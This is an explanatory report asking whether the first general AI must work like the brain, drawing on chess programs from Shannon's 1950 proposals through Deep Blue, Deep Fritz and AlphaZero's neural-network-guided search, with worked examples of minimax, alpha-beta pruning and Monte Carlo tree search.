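# Does general AI have to resemble the brain? Search, neural networks and the evidence from chess programs

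## The question, and how a program chooses a chess move

General AI, which researchers usually call artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a computer system that can do roughly the whole range of mental tasks people can do, rather than one task such as playing chess or transcribing speech. Because humans are the only known example of general intelligence, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes measuring progress towards AGI against human abilities. Human intelligence comes from the brain, so one plausible way to build general AI is to find out how the brain produces intelligence and make a machine do the same.

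A rival plan for building general AI relies on search instead of imitating the brain. Search means working out the consequences of possible steps before choosing one, and computers do it enormously faster than people. Enough search on enough hardware might produce general intelligence without help from neuroscience. The question is whether the first general AI must work as the brain does, or whether search and computing power could be enough.

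Much of the evidence comes from chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) picked the game because its rules and goal are sharply defined, because it is neither trivial nor hopeless, and because people generally suppose that playing it well takes thought. Shannon wrote that a machine that played well would force us either to admit that "mechanized thinking" is possible or to narrow our idea of thinking. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people preferred to narrow the idea. The Computer History Museum holds that Deep Blue's dependence on brute-force search made it irrelevant to the project of general AI. That conclusion seems too quick, because the match showed that a machine can play superb chess without playing the way people do. It is still worth asking whether the same is true of everything else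 people do with their minds.

### What would count as the first one

The answer depends on how one defines general AI, and definitions differ even within a single company. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI, distinguishes two levels in Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). "Minimal AGI" is a system that can do "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". Legg argues that a stricter definition would require abilities many people lack, and we do not deny that those people have general intelligence. "Full AGI" comes later, when a system can match the whole range of human thought, including rare achievements such as a new theory in physics or a great symphony. Legg guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away and full AGI within a decade, so the choice of definition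 could move the date by years.

Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, reserves the term for the higher standard. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Most people would fail that test, and so could a system that meets Legg's minimal standard.

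Legg's test has two stages. Examiners first give the system a large set of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team with full access to its inner workings spends a few months looking for any mental task that people can typically do and the system cannot. *A Definition of AGI* uses a third standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems across ten areas of ability with tests adapted from human psychology. The language model GPT-4 scored 27%, and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%.

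By some accounts the first general AI is already here. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks generality arrived even earlier, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt tasks nobody had trained them for. If he is right, the first general AI has already been built, and it was a neural network that predicts words. Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026) reports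 that Legg still considered it premature in September 2026 to say that AGI had been achieved.

None of these definitions mentions how the system has to work. The essay that launched the DeepMind Institute, which Legg and Hassabis help to direct, does define AGI by reference to the human brain, but it requires the brain's cognitive capabilities, not its machinery. In 2023, Meredith Morris and colleagues at DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions and made this point a principle. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes their approach, they judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. That approach suits this report, because a definition that required brain-like workings would settle the question before anyone had looked at a machine.

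### The game tree and minimax

Chess programmers count moves in plies. A ply is one move by one player, so a move and its reply make two plies. A game tree can start from any position. It has a branch for each legal move, then a branch from each resulting position for each legal reply, and so on. Any path through the tree from the starting position is a line of play.

If a computer could follow every branch to the end of the game, it could work backwards from the final wins, draws and losses and play perfectly. Real programs have to stop partway and estimate who is ahead, using a rule called the evaluation function. Shannon's illustrative version gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn (all weaknesses) and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The score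 is White's total minus Black's. If White is a knight up and a pawn down, has one more doubled pawn than Black, and has five more legal moves, the score is 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +2, which favours White. Shannon offered the half-point and tenth-point values only as rough guesses.

Now take a level position in which White is considering just two moves, and Black has two replies to each.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score after the reply |
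|---|---|---|
| Knight takes pawn | Black retakes the knight | −2 |
| Knight takes pawn | Black plays elsewhere | +1 |
| Rook to an open file | Black brings up a rook to oppose it | 0 |
| Rook to an open file | Black pushes a pawn | +0.5 |

Black wants the score low, and White wants it high. If the knight takes the pawn, Black will retake, so that move is worth −2 to White rather than the +1 it would be worth if Black didn't retake. If the rook moves, Black's best reply holds White to 0, so White moves the rook. This procedure, called minimax, takes the minimum score over Black's replies to each move, then the maximum over White's moves. For a deeper tree, the program scores the positions at the far end and works back to the current position, alternating between minimum and maximum.

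A program that looked only one ply ahead would have taken the pawn, because White is then a pawn up. Shannon recognized that this kind of evaluation function means little in the middle of an exchange, so a program should apply it only to quiet positions, where no capture is about to change the material count.

### How big the tree is

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead six plies (three moves by each side) produces 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, sequences of moves. Shannon used a figure of 30 legal moves, drawn from master games, and rounded the six-ply total to 10⁹. At one microsecond per position, a very optimistic speed in 1950, a machine would need more than 16 minutes to choose one move and would still play weakly.

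Shannon estimated that each pair of moves offers about a thousand possibilities and that a typical game lasts 40 pairs, which makes 10¹²⁰ possible games. He wrote that a machine checking one game every microsecond would take over 10⁹⁰ years to find its first move. The division actually gives more than 10¹⁰⁶ years, but either figure rules out checking every game. Storing the right move for every position is also impractical, because Shannon put the number of possible positions at roughly 10⁴³.

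Programmers found a way to skip much of the tree without changing the answer. In the example above, suppose the program examines the rook move first and finds that it guarantees White a score of 0. It then examines the knight capture and finds that one reply lets Black hold White to −2. It can skip Black's other reply, because the capture is already worse than the rook move. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, can cut the effective number of branches at each ply from 38 (the museum's figure for legal moves) to 6 or even 3. At 6 branches, six plies come to fewer than 47,000 lines. But the growth is still exponential, because each extra ply multiplies the number of lines.

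### Every move, or only the plausible ones

Shannon described two ways for a chess program to use limited computing time. A type A program examines every legal move to a fixed depth. It is simple to write, but it wastes time because most of the lines it follows are absurd, and it may stop partway through an exchange of pieces. A type B program tries to examine only the lines worth examining, as good human players do.

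Shannon proposed two rules to make type B work. One tests whether a position is quiet enough to score. If pieces are hanging, the program keeps searching, up to a limit of perhaps ten moves. The other rates how much each move deserves attention, with checks, captures and attacks rated high, defensive moves in the middle and most others low. The rating a move needs rises as the program searches deeper, so it considers all of its own first moves and then fewer and fewer continuations. The rating rule is delicate because a move that seems to give a piece away is sometimes the strongest on the board, and a program that discards it immediately will miss it.

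That weakness largely decided which type did better for a few decades, because handwritten rules for ignoring moves kept excluding moves that mattered. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* records that most programmers preferred type B until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms made type A programs stronger. Most programs today are closer to type A, with some of type B's selectivity added back.

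Shannon also sketched a program that would recognise familiar kinds of position, as a master does, and take its ideas from them. This was hard to build because a person can learn a general pattern from one or two examples, while a computer of 1950 needed every condition and exception spelled out. Still, Shannon did not want programmers to "design the strategy in our own image". Computers were fast and accurate but poor at recognition, so he thought a good program should rely more on brute calculation than a person does, with a little selection to help. For chess, this was one answer to whether a machine should copy us, but it depended on computers being weak at recognition, which has since changed.

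Type A and type B are both kinds of search, and it helps to sort chess programs by how much they search and what guides the search. Brute force examines as many possibilities as the hardware allows, with little judgment about which deserve attention. In guided search, the program uses judgment it has learned, rather than rules a programmer wrote, to choose which possibilities to examine. A program with no search picks a move from the current position without trying any continuations. The boundaries are not sharp. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, describes how Monte Carlo tree search surprised game programmers in 2006 because it samples lines partly at random and deliberately leaves some moves out. Programmers used to minimax had assumed that a program had to try every move, yet in Go the sampling worked much better.

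### Neural networks and language models

Learned judgment now nearly always comes from a neural network, a large set of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results, applies a simple rule to the total and passes the output on. What the network can do depends on its weights, which may number in the thousands or many billions. In chess, a policy network takes in a position and identifies moves that are likely to be good, and a value network estimates who is winning. The value network does the job of Shannon's evaluation function, but nobody has to specify the penalty for features such as a doubled pawn.

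Training sets the weights. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which way to nudge each weight to reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

Reinforcement learning trains a program with rewards instead of a supply of right answers. The program acts, and the training procedure makes the choices that led to a reward, such as a won game, more likely. In chess, the program can generate its own training games by playing against itself.

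A transformer is a type of neural network that processes sequences, such as the words of a sentence or the moves of a game. Each layer updates every item in the sequence using information from other items, and the network calculates how much weight to give each of them for each new input. Google researchers introduced the design in 2017.

A language model is a network, today usually a transformer, first trained to predict the next word in a text. To write, it predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Further training, including reinforcement learning, turns it into an assistant that answers questions or works through a problem in writing before answering. This written working is one form of test-time compute, which is computation done while answering rather than during training. In their survey of chess research, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi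 (2026) note that language models, unlike chess engines, are not built around an explicit search of the game tree.

### Behaviour, method and wiring

"Works like the brain" can mean at least three things. A machine can behave like a person, giving the same answers or playing the same moves. It can use the same method to choose them. Or it can have the same physical wiring, with the same kinds of units and connections carrying out the method.

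The division draws heavily on the work of the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in his book *Vision* (1982) that one has to understand any information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, the representations and steps it uses, and the hardware that performs those steps. In the standard example, addition, a cash register and a child with a pencil compute the same sums, probably by different steps and certainly with different parts. Behaviour is a slightly looser idea than Marr's top level, which also covers the purpose of the computation, but it is precise enough for comparing machines with people.

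A program can resemble the brain at one level without resembling it at others. When Ciancarini and Pareschi classified studies for their survey, they did not count strong moves alone as evidence that a player had looked ahead or planned. The same method can also run on very different hardware. Shannon remarked that the designer of a chess program could in principle work out its every move by hand, given enough time. Neural networks are harder to classify because they mostly run on ordinary chips, and any brain-like wiring is in connections that the software simulates.

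Methods can also be more or less alike. Plaat describes a chess program's search as simulating how many players look ahead in their heads, so even a brute-force program has something in common with a human player if both are described in broad enough terms. Anyone who says that a machine does or does not think as we do has chosen a level and an amount of detail at which to compare them, whether or not they mention it.

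The definitions of general AI above measure a system against what people can do, so a system that meets them must behave a good deal like us. The open question is whether a machine can meet that standard with a method or wiring unlike ours.

### Elo ratings

Comparisons of chess programs lean heavily on the Elo rating, a number for playing strength named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, then

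expected score = 1/(1+10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. With a lead of 200 points the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, so the stronger player should take about 76 points from 100 games. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91.

Adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A rating is meaningful only relative to others in the same pool, a group of players rated by their games against one another. Tournament players form one pool, users of a chess website another, and programs that play each other on fixed hardware at a fixed speed a third. The formula can't use the 700-point gap between a program rated 3500 on a computer list and a grandmaster rated 2800 by the international chess federation unless enough games between people and programs link the two lists. Even among programs, a rating based on games with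 a minute per move does not carry over to games with a tenth of a second per move.

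## Deep Blue: fast search with handwritten judgment

IBM built Deep Blue to beat the world chess champion. In February 1996, it played a six-game match in Philadelphia against the champion, Garry Kasparov, and won the opening game but lost the match 4–2. IBM's team rebuilt the machine, and the new version won the rematch 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second, the next three were draws, and he lost the last in 19 moves. Deep Blue was the first program to beat a reigning world champion in a match under tournament conditions.

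### Chips, software and grandmasters

Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, three of the builders, described the 1997 machine in the paper *Deep Blue* (2002). An IBM supercomputer with 30 processors shared the search with 480 special chips, which could only search and score chess positions. One processor searched the first few plies from the position on the board and passed the resulting positions to the other processors, which searched a little further before passing theirs to the chips. Each chip searched another four or five plies, followed out any captures and scored the final positions. The software on the processors made the complicated decisions about which lines to pursue because it was easy to change, though slow. The chips were inflexible but much faster, so they searched the last few plies, which contain most of the positions in any game tree.

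According to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so 480 of them could in theory have searched about a billion. The actual speed was lower because a search can't be divided evenly enough to give every chip useful work all the time. In play, the whole system searched about 100 million positions a second when the position was full of threats and close to 200 million when it was quiet. Over the longer searches of the 1997 match it averaged 126 million, which is lower than the usual figure of 200 million.

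The chips evaluated positions with a function of the kind Shannon had sketched, but much larger. The function assigned values to about 8,000 features, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated patterns of pawns or threats to the king. People devised the features and set most of the values by hand. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* reports that IBM hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin for the rematch, and that he worked full-time from August 1996 on testing and improving the program's chess knowledge. Kasparov felt afterwards that the machine had won more through its evaluation of positions than through its speed, and the IBM team agreed that better evaluation was the main improvement.

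Deep Blue also had human help at the start of the game. Grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions with a move for each, and a summary of 700,000 master games nudged the program towards moves that had worked for strong players. For the end of the game, it had tables covering every position with five or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns. Programmers compute such tables by working backwards from checkmate, so the program could look up the result in those positions instead of evaluating them.

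### Alpha-beta pruning, step by step

Deep Blue needed both speed and alpha-beta pruning, which let it skip much of the search tree. At 200 million positions a second, following every line for eight plies would have taken more than three hours, and Deep Blue had about three minutes a move. With pruning, it typically looked about 12 plies ahead in that time.

The method tracks two numbers. Alpha is the score White is already sure of, given the lines examined so far. Beta is the score Black can already hold White to. The program stops examining a line once its score cannot fall between the two, because one of the players would avoid that line. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) shows this with a small tree in which White has two possible moves, Black has two possible replies to each, and White has two possible moves after each reply, which makes eight final positions.

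| White's move | Black's reply | Scores White can then choose between |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 5 or 4 |
| A | A2 | 6 or 1 |
| B | B1 | 9 or 7 |
| B | B2 | 3 or 2 |

The program starts with move A and reply A1. White would choose 5 over 4, so Black can hold White to 5 after move A, and beta is now 5. The program then turns to reply A2 and finds a 6. White would get at least 6 there, so Black will prefer A1 whatever the other score is, and the program skips that score, a 1. Move A is worth 5, so alpha is 5 when the program turns to move B.

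If Black replies B1, White can get 9, but Black can reply B2 instead, and then White gets only 3. Move B is therefore worth 3, and White plays A. The program has examined seven of the eight final positions, so it has saved little work.

Suppose the program had looked at B2 before B1. It would have found that Black could hold White to 3, which is less than the 5 available from move A, and abandoned move B without looking at B1. That brings the count down to five. The answer is the same in either order, but the saving depends on trying good moves first.

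If the program always tries the best move first, the number of final positions it has to examine is

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where W is the number of legal moves in each position, D is the depth in plies, and the brackets mean rounding D/2 up and down. For the small tree this gives 2² + 2¹ − 1 = 5. For chess, with 35 moves and six plies, it gives 35³ + 35³ − 1 = 85,749, against about 1.8 billion for the full tree.

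The formula comes from two proofs the program must complete. To show that White can get at least a certain score, it must consider every Black reply but only one good White answer to each. To show that White cannot get more, it must consider every White move but only one good Black reply to each. Each proof branches only at every second ply, so its size is roughly the square root of the full tree's. The two proofs share one line of play, so the formula subtracts 1 to avoid counting it twice. In the best case, a program can look twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

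A program cannot identify the best move before searching, so it estimates which moves are likely to be best by searching one ply deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the moves that scored best in the previous search. The early searches add little time because the last one is so much bigger. The program also stores positions it has already searched, since different orders of moves often lead to the same position. Plaat reports that in strong programs the first move tried is the best in more than 90% of positions.

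### How brute was it?

Alpha-beta pruning makes a search smaller by skipping lines, and it decides which to skip without judging the chess. The program skips the 1 in the example because it has proved that the 1 can't matter, and it would do the same if the scores came from draughts. Most of the moves Deep Blue discarded were ruled out by this kind of proof, whereas a master glances at a move and decides that it isn't worth thinking about. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, blurred the difference in comments on the 1996 match. In *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, he counts Deep Blue's ability to discard useless moves as the sort of selectivity that people use.

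Deep Blue did use something closer to judgment when choosing which lines to search more deeply. A search that stops at a fixed depth can suffer from the horizon effect. Marsland gives an example in which Black is about to lose the queen to a bishop. The program can block the bishop with a pawn, and when the bishop takes it, block with another. After four pawns and eight plies the queen is still on the board, so the program treats the queen as safe. Deep Blue's designers dealt with such problems by extending forcing lines. If a player had only one good reply to a threat, for instance, the program searched beyond its usual limit, and a chain of such replies could take it far past 12 plies.

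Deep Blue seldom searched a line less deeply than usual, because its designers wanted it to follow every sequence of moves to a reasonable minimum depth to guard against simple oversights. This was cautious but sensible, given the record of programs that discarded moves based on rough guesses, a practice Marsland had called "error prone and dangerous".

Deep Blue searched broadly, examining a vast number of silly moves because nobody trusted a rule for ignoring them. But it searched some lines more deeply than others, and its scoring of positions drew on years of human chess knowledge. "Brute force" fairly describes the search, but not the whole machine. Searching 200 million positions a second would not have produced good moves if Deep Blue had been unable to tell a good position from a bad one.

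### Beating champions with fewer positions

In the decade after the match, programs that searched far fewer positions than Deep Blue played as well or better. Their results complicate the view that the match was a simple win for computing power over human knowledge, which is how Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" later used it.

| Date | Program | Positions a second | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
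| May 1997 | Deep Blue | up to about 200 million | Kasparov, world champion | Program won 3½–2½ |
| October 2002 | Deep Fritz | 3.5 million | Vladimir Kramnik, world champion | 4–4 |
| January–February 2003 | Deep Junior | 3 million | Kasparov, ranked first but no longer champion | 3–3 |
| November–December 2006 | Deep Fritz | about 9.5 million | Kramnik, world champion | Program won 4–2 |

The 2002 speed comes from a Reuters report in Dawn, *Kramnik trounces Deep Fritz* (2002). The headline was premature, since Kramnik led after three games but lost two of the next three. Rediff (2003) compared Deep Junior directly with Deep Blue and said that Deep Junior evaluated positions better, while running on eight ordinary processors. The 2006 match result comes from an announcement by FIDE, the international chess federation, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006).

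The 2006 speed comes from a long-lens photograph of the program's screen during the second game. Friedel (2022), in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, reports that Deep Fritz was searching 9.462 million positions a second and had reached 18 plies in 28 seconds, with selected lines going much deeper. That is about 265 million positions, which Deep Blue could search in about two seconds at its average speed.

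Alpha-beta pruning alone cannot explain such a depth. Even if each side had only 20 legal moves, the formula above gives about a trillion final positions at 18 plies, nearly 4,000 times as many as the program had searched. Storing repeated positions would close part of the gap. The program probably closed most of the rest by cutting short lines that looked unpromising, which Deep Blue's designers had been wary of doing. According to an analysis quoted in Coding Horror's *Chess*, Deep Fritz reached a similar depth to Deep Blue's by narrowing its search to the strongest lines, while Deep Blue spent much of its time on bad moves.

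These were short matches, and the 2006 result was partly due to a blunder. In the second game, Kramnik had at least a draw but overlooked a checkmate in one move. Had he drawn, the program would still have won the match, 3½–2½, though he might have played the later games differently. But the conditions favored the human more than in 1997. Friedel says Kramnik received the latest version of Deep Fritz months in advance to look for weaknesses, whereas Kasparov had faced a machine that IBM prepared in secret.

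Hsu suggested in 1999 that a new chip searching 30 million positions a second might let a desktop computer beat the world champion. A desktop computer later did so at a third of that speed, without a special chip. In August 2009, a chess program running on a phone with a 528 MHz processor scored nine wins and a draw in a tournament with grandmasters in Buenos Aires, according to its maker's page, HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*. The phone played only ten games, none of them against a world champion, but enormous computing power cannot explain its result.

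Speed still mattered, since even 3 million positions a second is far more than anyone could consciously consider. But the number needed to match a champion fell by a factor of 20 to 60 within a decade, as programmers found better ways to choose and judge positions. Deep Blue's win therefore does not show that a machine needs to search 200 million positions a second to play at that level.

### Hofstadter's prediction

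In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program that could only play chess would ever be able to beat every human player. He thought programs might come to beat anyone at chess, but that they would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people. A program asked for a game might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

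Deep Blue clearly refuted Hofstadter. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, the computer scientist Davis points out that all the machine could do was produce an extraordinarily good next move. It could not have said whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, or even what checkmate is.

Davis nevertheless thought that Hofstadter was right about a deeper point, the power of abstraction, which was the real theme of his book. Davis took Kasparov's 1996 win as proof, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out what sort of opponent he faced and steering towards positions it handled badly. Kasparov lost a year later, although he could still abstract in the same way. Davis had allowed for this, arguing that even if a machine won at chess, a reasoner who can abstract would still be vastly more creative and adaptable.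 That may well be true, but chess was no longer evidence for it after Kasparov's loss.

"I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," Hofstadter said in 1996, according to The Spokesman-Review. He thought Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping one's wings. By 2013 he was indifferent to the machine's success. Chance and Necessity (2014), a blog discussing a magazine profile of Hofstadter, quotes him as asking, "Deep Blue plays very good chess--so what?" He wanted to know how people think, and he had learned nothing about that from the match.

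This later view seems right about the science of the mind, since a machine built to win at chess can do so without teaching us how Kasparov played. It is weaker as a claim about what thought is, because it narrows the idea of thinking to exclude chess, as Shannon had foreseen, and one can do the same with any task once a machine manages it. The AI researcher McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, used the same comparison with flight to argue the opposite. McDermott wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Both views accept that Deep Blue's method differs from a person's, but they disagree about whether it counts as thinking.

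Chess turned out not to need general intelligence, but the 1979 prediction could still be true of other tasks. Holding a good conversation about anything a person might bring up is much more likely to need general intelligence, and Deep Blue could not do that at all.

### Mere calculation

Many people dismissed the victory, saying the machine only calculated. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov describes Deep Blue as intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. The philosopher John Searle had already compared it to a pocket calculator. He said that chess is mathematically trivial because every position has a best move, and that human intelligence requires consciousness.

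The comparison with a calculator is a weaker objection than it sounds, because a calculator follows a procedure that is certain to give the right answer. Every chess position has a best move, but Deep Blue had to estimate which move that was unless the position was in its endgame tables. Consciousness is a separate question, since defining general AI by what a system can do leaves open whether the system feels anything.

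McDermott agreed with critics that Deep Blue was not intelligent, or at most "a little bit" so, but his reason was that it was so narrow. It could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or discuss the game it had just won. The critics complained instead that it searched blindly, without understanding. McDermott replied that any successful explanation of intelligence will break it down into small steps that are not intelligent themselves, and that those steps will look just as blind.

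In *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that Kasparov's brain was itself, as far as anyone knew, a "massively parallel search engine" with superb methods for not wasting time on unlikely lines. Neurons don't understand chess, he reasoned, so whatever they contribute must be brute mechanical work of some kind. In his view, saying that Kasparov used intuition meant only that Kasparov could not tell how the good moves came to mind. Dennett also saw nothing unfair in programmers having done much of Deep Blue's thinking in advance, because coaches, books and centuries of other players had done the same for Kasparov. He granted that Kasparov's search tree must have had a very different shape from Deep Blue's, but denied that this amounted to an entirely different way of choosing a move.

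Dennett's argument refutes the idea that mechanical work cannot add up to good judgment, since Kasparov's own judgment came from mechanical work in his brain. It also shows that introspection is a poor guide to how a player chooses moves, because people are unaware of so much of what their brains do.

But Dennett is too quick to infer search from mechanical work. In a hypothetical example from McDermott's article, much of a grandmaster's skill comes from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. That would be laborious and entirely mechanical, but it would not be a search through future moves. The simplicity of neurons therefore cannot settle whether Kasparov's method was like Deep Blue's, which depends on how chess masters think. A machine could also do an enormous amount of arithmetic on each position and examine comparatively few positions, but in 2007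 no program of champion strength worked that way.

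## AlphaZero and Stockfish: search guided by a neural network

DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017. The program started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Within a day it was beating Stockfish, which had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading tournament for chess programs.

The method came from Go. Plaat recalls that games programmers had long regarded neural networks as too slow and inaccurate to be useful. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with search, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, 4–1. Experts had thought such a win was at least a decade away.

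### One network with two outputs

AlphaZero has a single network that serves as both a policy network and a value network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the network's input as a stack of 119 grids, each the size of a chessboard. Most of them mark where each kind of piece stands in the current position and the seven before it. The rest hold other facts needed to apply the rules, such as whether a player may still castle.

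The network's first output is a probability for each possible move. The second is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result of the game, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

### Choosing what to examine

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds the game tree one position at a time. Each step, called a simulation, starts from the position on the board and follows moves through the tree built so far until it reaches a new position. The program runs the network once on that position and stores the move probabilities. It then includes the network's value for that position in the running average of every move on the path, switching the sign at alternate plies because a good position for White is a bad one for Black. AlphaZero uses the network's value where the earliest versions of the method, in 2006, judged a new position by playing more or less random moves to the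 end of the game.

On the way down, the program has to choose a move in each position it passes through. Silver and colleagues describe the choice in words: it favours moves with a high average value, a high probability from the network and few visits so far. The usual formula picks the move with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √N(parent) / (1 + N(move))

Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, and P is the probability the network assigns to it. N(parent) is the number of visits to the position where the move is chosen, N(move) is the number of those visits in which the search chose this move, and c sets the weight given to exploration.

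If c = 1 and a position has 10 visits, a move with a Q of 0.5, a P of 0.1 and 9 visits scores 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.16/10, or about 0.53. A move with a Q of 0.3, a P of 0.6 and 1 visit scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 3.16/2, or about 1.25. The program explores the second move, even though the first has done better so far, because the second has a high P from the network and has been visited only once.

Suppose the second move's average then drops to 0.1 and stays there. Over three more visits, its score falls to 0.76, 0.62 and finally 0.53. That sends the program back to the first move, which by now scores 0.54. When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

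This does much to solve the problem that made Shannon's type B programs fail, which was that their rules for discarding bad moves also discarded good ones. Here a low probability only means that the search tries the move later. If an untried move starts with a Q of 0 and the network gives it a probability of one in a thousand, its score reaches 0.5 once the position has had 250,000 visits. At AlphaZero's speed in its 2018 match, that takes about four seconds for a move from the current position, but much longer for one deep in the tree.

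One strong reply can refute a chess move, however bad the other replies are. Averaging accounts for this because the formula also chooses the opponent's moves, so a strong reply soon gets most of the visits and dominates the average. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging has an advantage when a network evaluates the positions. If ten moves are all worth exactly 0 and the estimates are wrong by up to 0.2 in either direction, minimax takes the highest estimate and may return +0.2, while an average comes out near 0. They offered this as a reason why a network might work better with Monte Carlo tree search than with Deep Blue's kind of search. Chess programmers later tested this idea.

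### Learning from its own search

The network starts with random weights, so AlphaZero plays randomly at first. It improves by playing games against itself, running 800 simulations for each move, which takes about 40 milliseconds. It selects moves with probability proportional to how often the search visited them, rather than always playing the most visited one. It also adds some noise to the network's move probabilities so that the games differ.

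Every position from these games supplies two targets for training. One is z, the final result of the game. The other is π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where v is the network's value, p is its probability for each move, and the sum runs over the moves. A further small term discourages very large weights.

If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If the search spent 560 of its 800 simulations on one move and 240 on another, π is 0.7 for the first move and 0.3 for the second. If the network had given those moves probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the second term is about 1.19, and it would fall to 0.61 if the network's probabilities matched π. Training therefore shifts the value towards a win and the probabilities towards the move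 that received more simulations.

The network learns to predict, in one step, the result of a search using 800 simulations. The search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone, so training on its results improves the network. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

DeepMind trained AlphaZero on chess for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, drawn from 44 million games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours and finished training after nine. Training was this fast because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, were playing the games. One chip would have needed about five years. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000, so AlphaZero needed far more practice than any human player.

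The same method worked for Go and shogi (Japanese chess), although DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. That makes AlphaZero much more general than Deep Blue, but its search still needs exact rules that determine the position after each move and the result at the end of the game. Most problems outside games don't come with such rules.

### The matches against Stockfish

DeepMind based its 2017 announcement on a 100-game match and followed it with a longer one. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported the second match in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science* in December 2018.

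| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 processor threads, 1 GB of memory for stored positions | 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Positions a second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |
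| Positions a second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |

Chess programmers had objected to the conditions of the first match. Stockfish normally saves time on easy moves to spend on critical ones, and a fixed minute per move prevented that. The match also used a year-old version of Stockfish, with little memory for so many threads and no opening book.

DeepMind answered most of this in 2018. The second match gave Stockfish as many cores as it had in the TCEC championship and let both programs manage their own time. AlphaZero also won extra matches against a newer development version of Stockfish, against Stockfish with a strong opening book, and from the championship's starting positions. It still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

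The critics did have a point about the size of the win. Counting draws as half a win, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and 57.45% in the second, or about 52 points. It was still clearly the stronger program in the second match, but its lead was roughly half as large.

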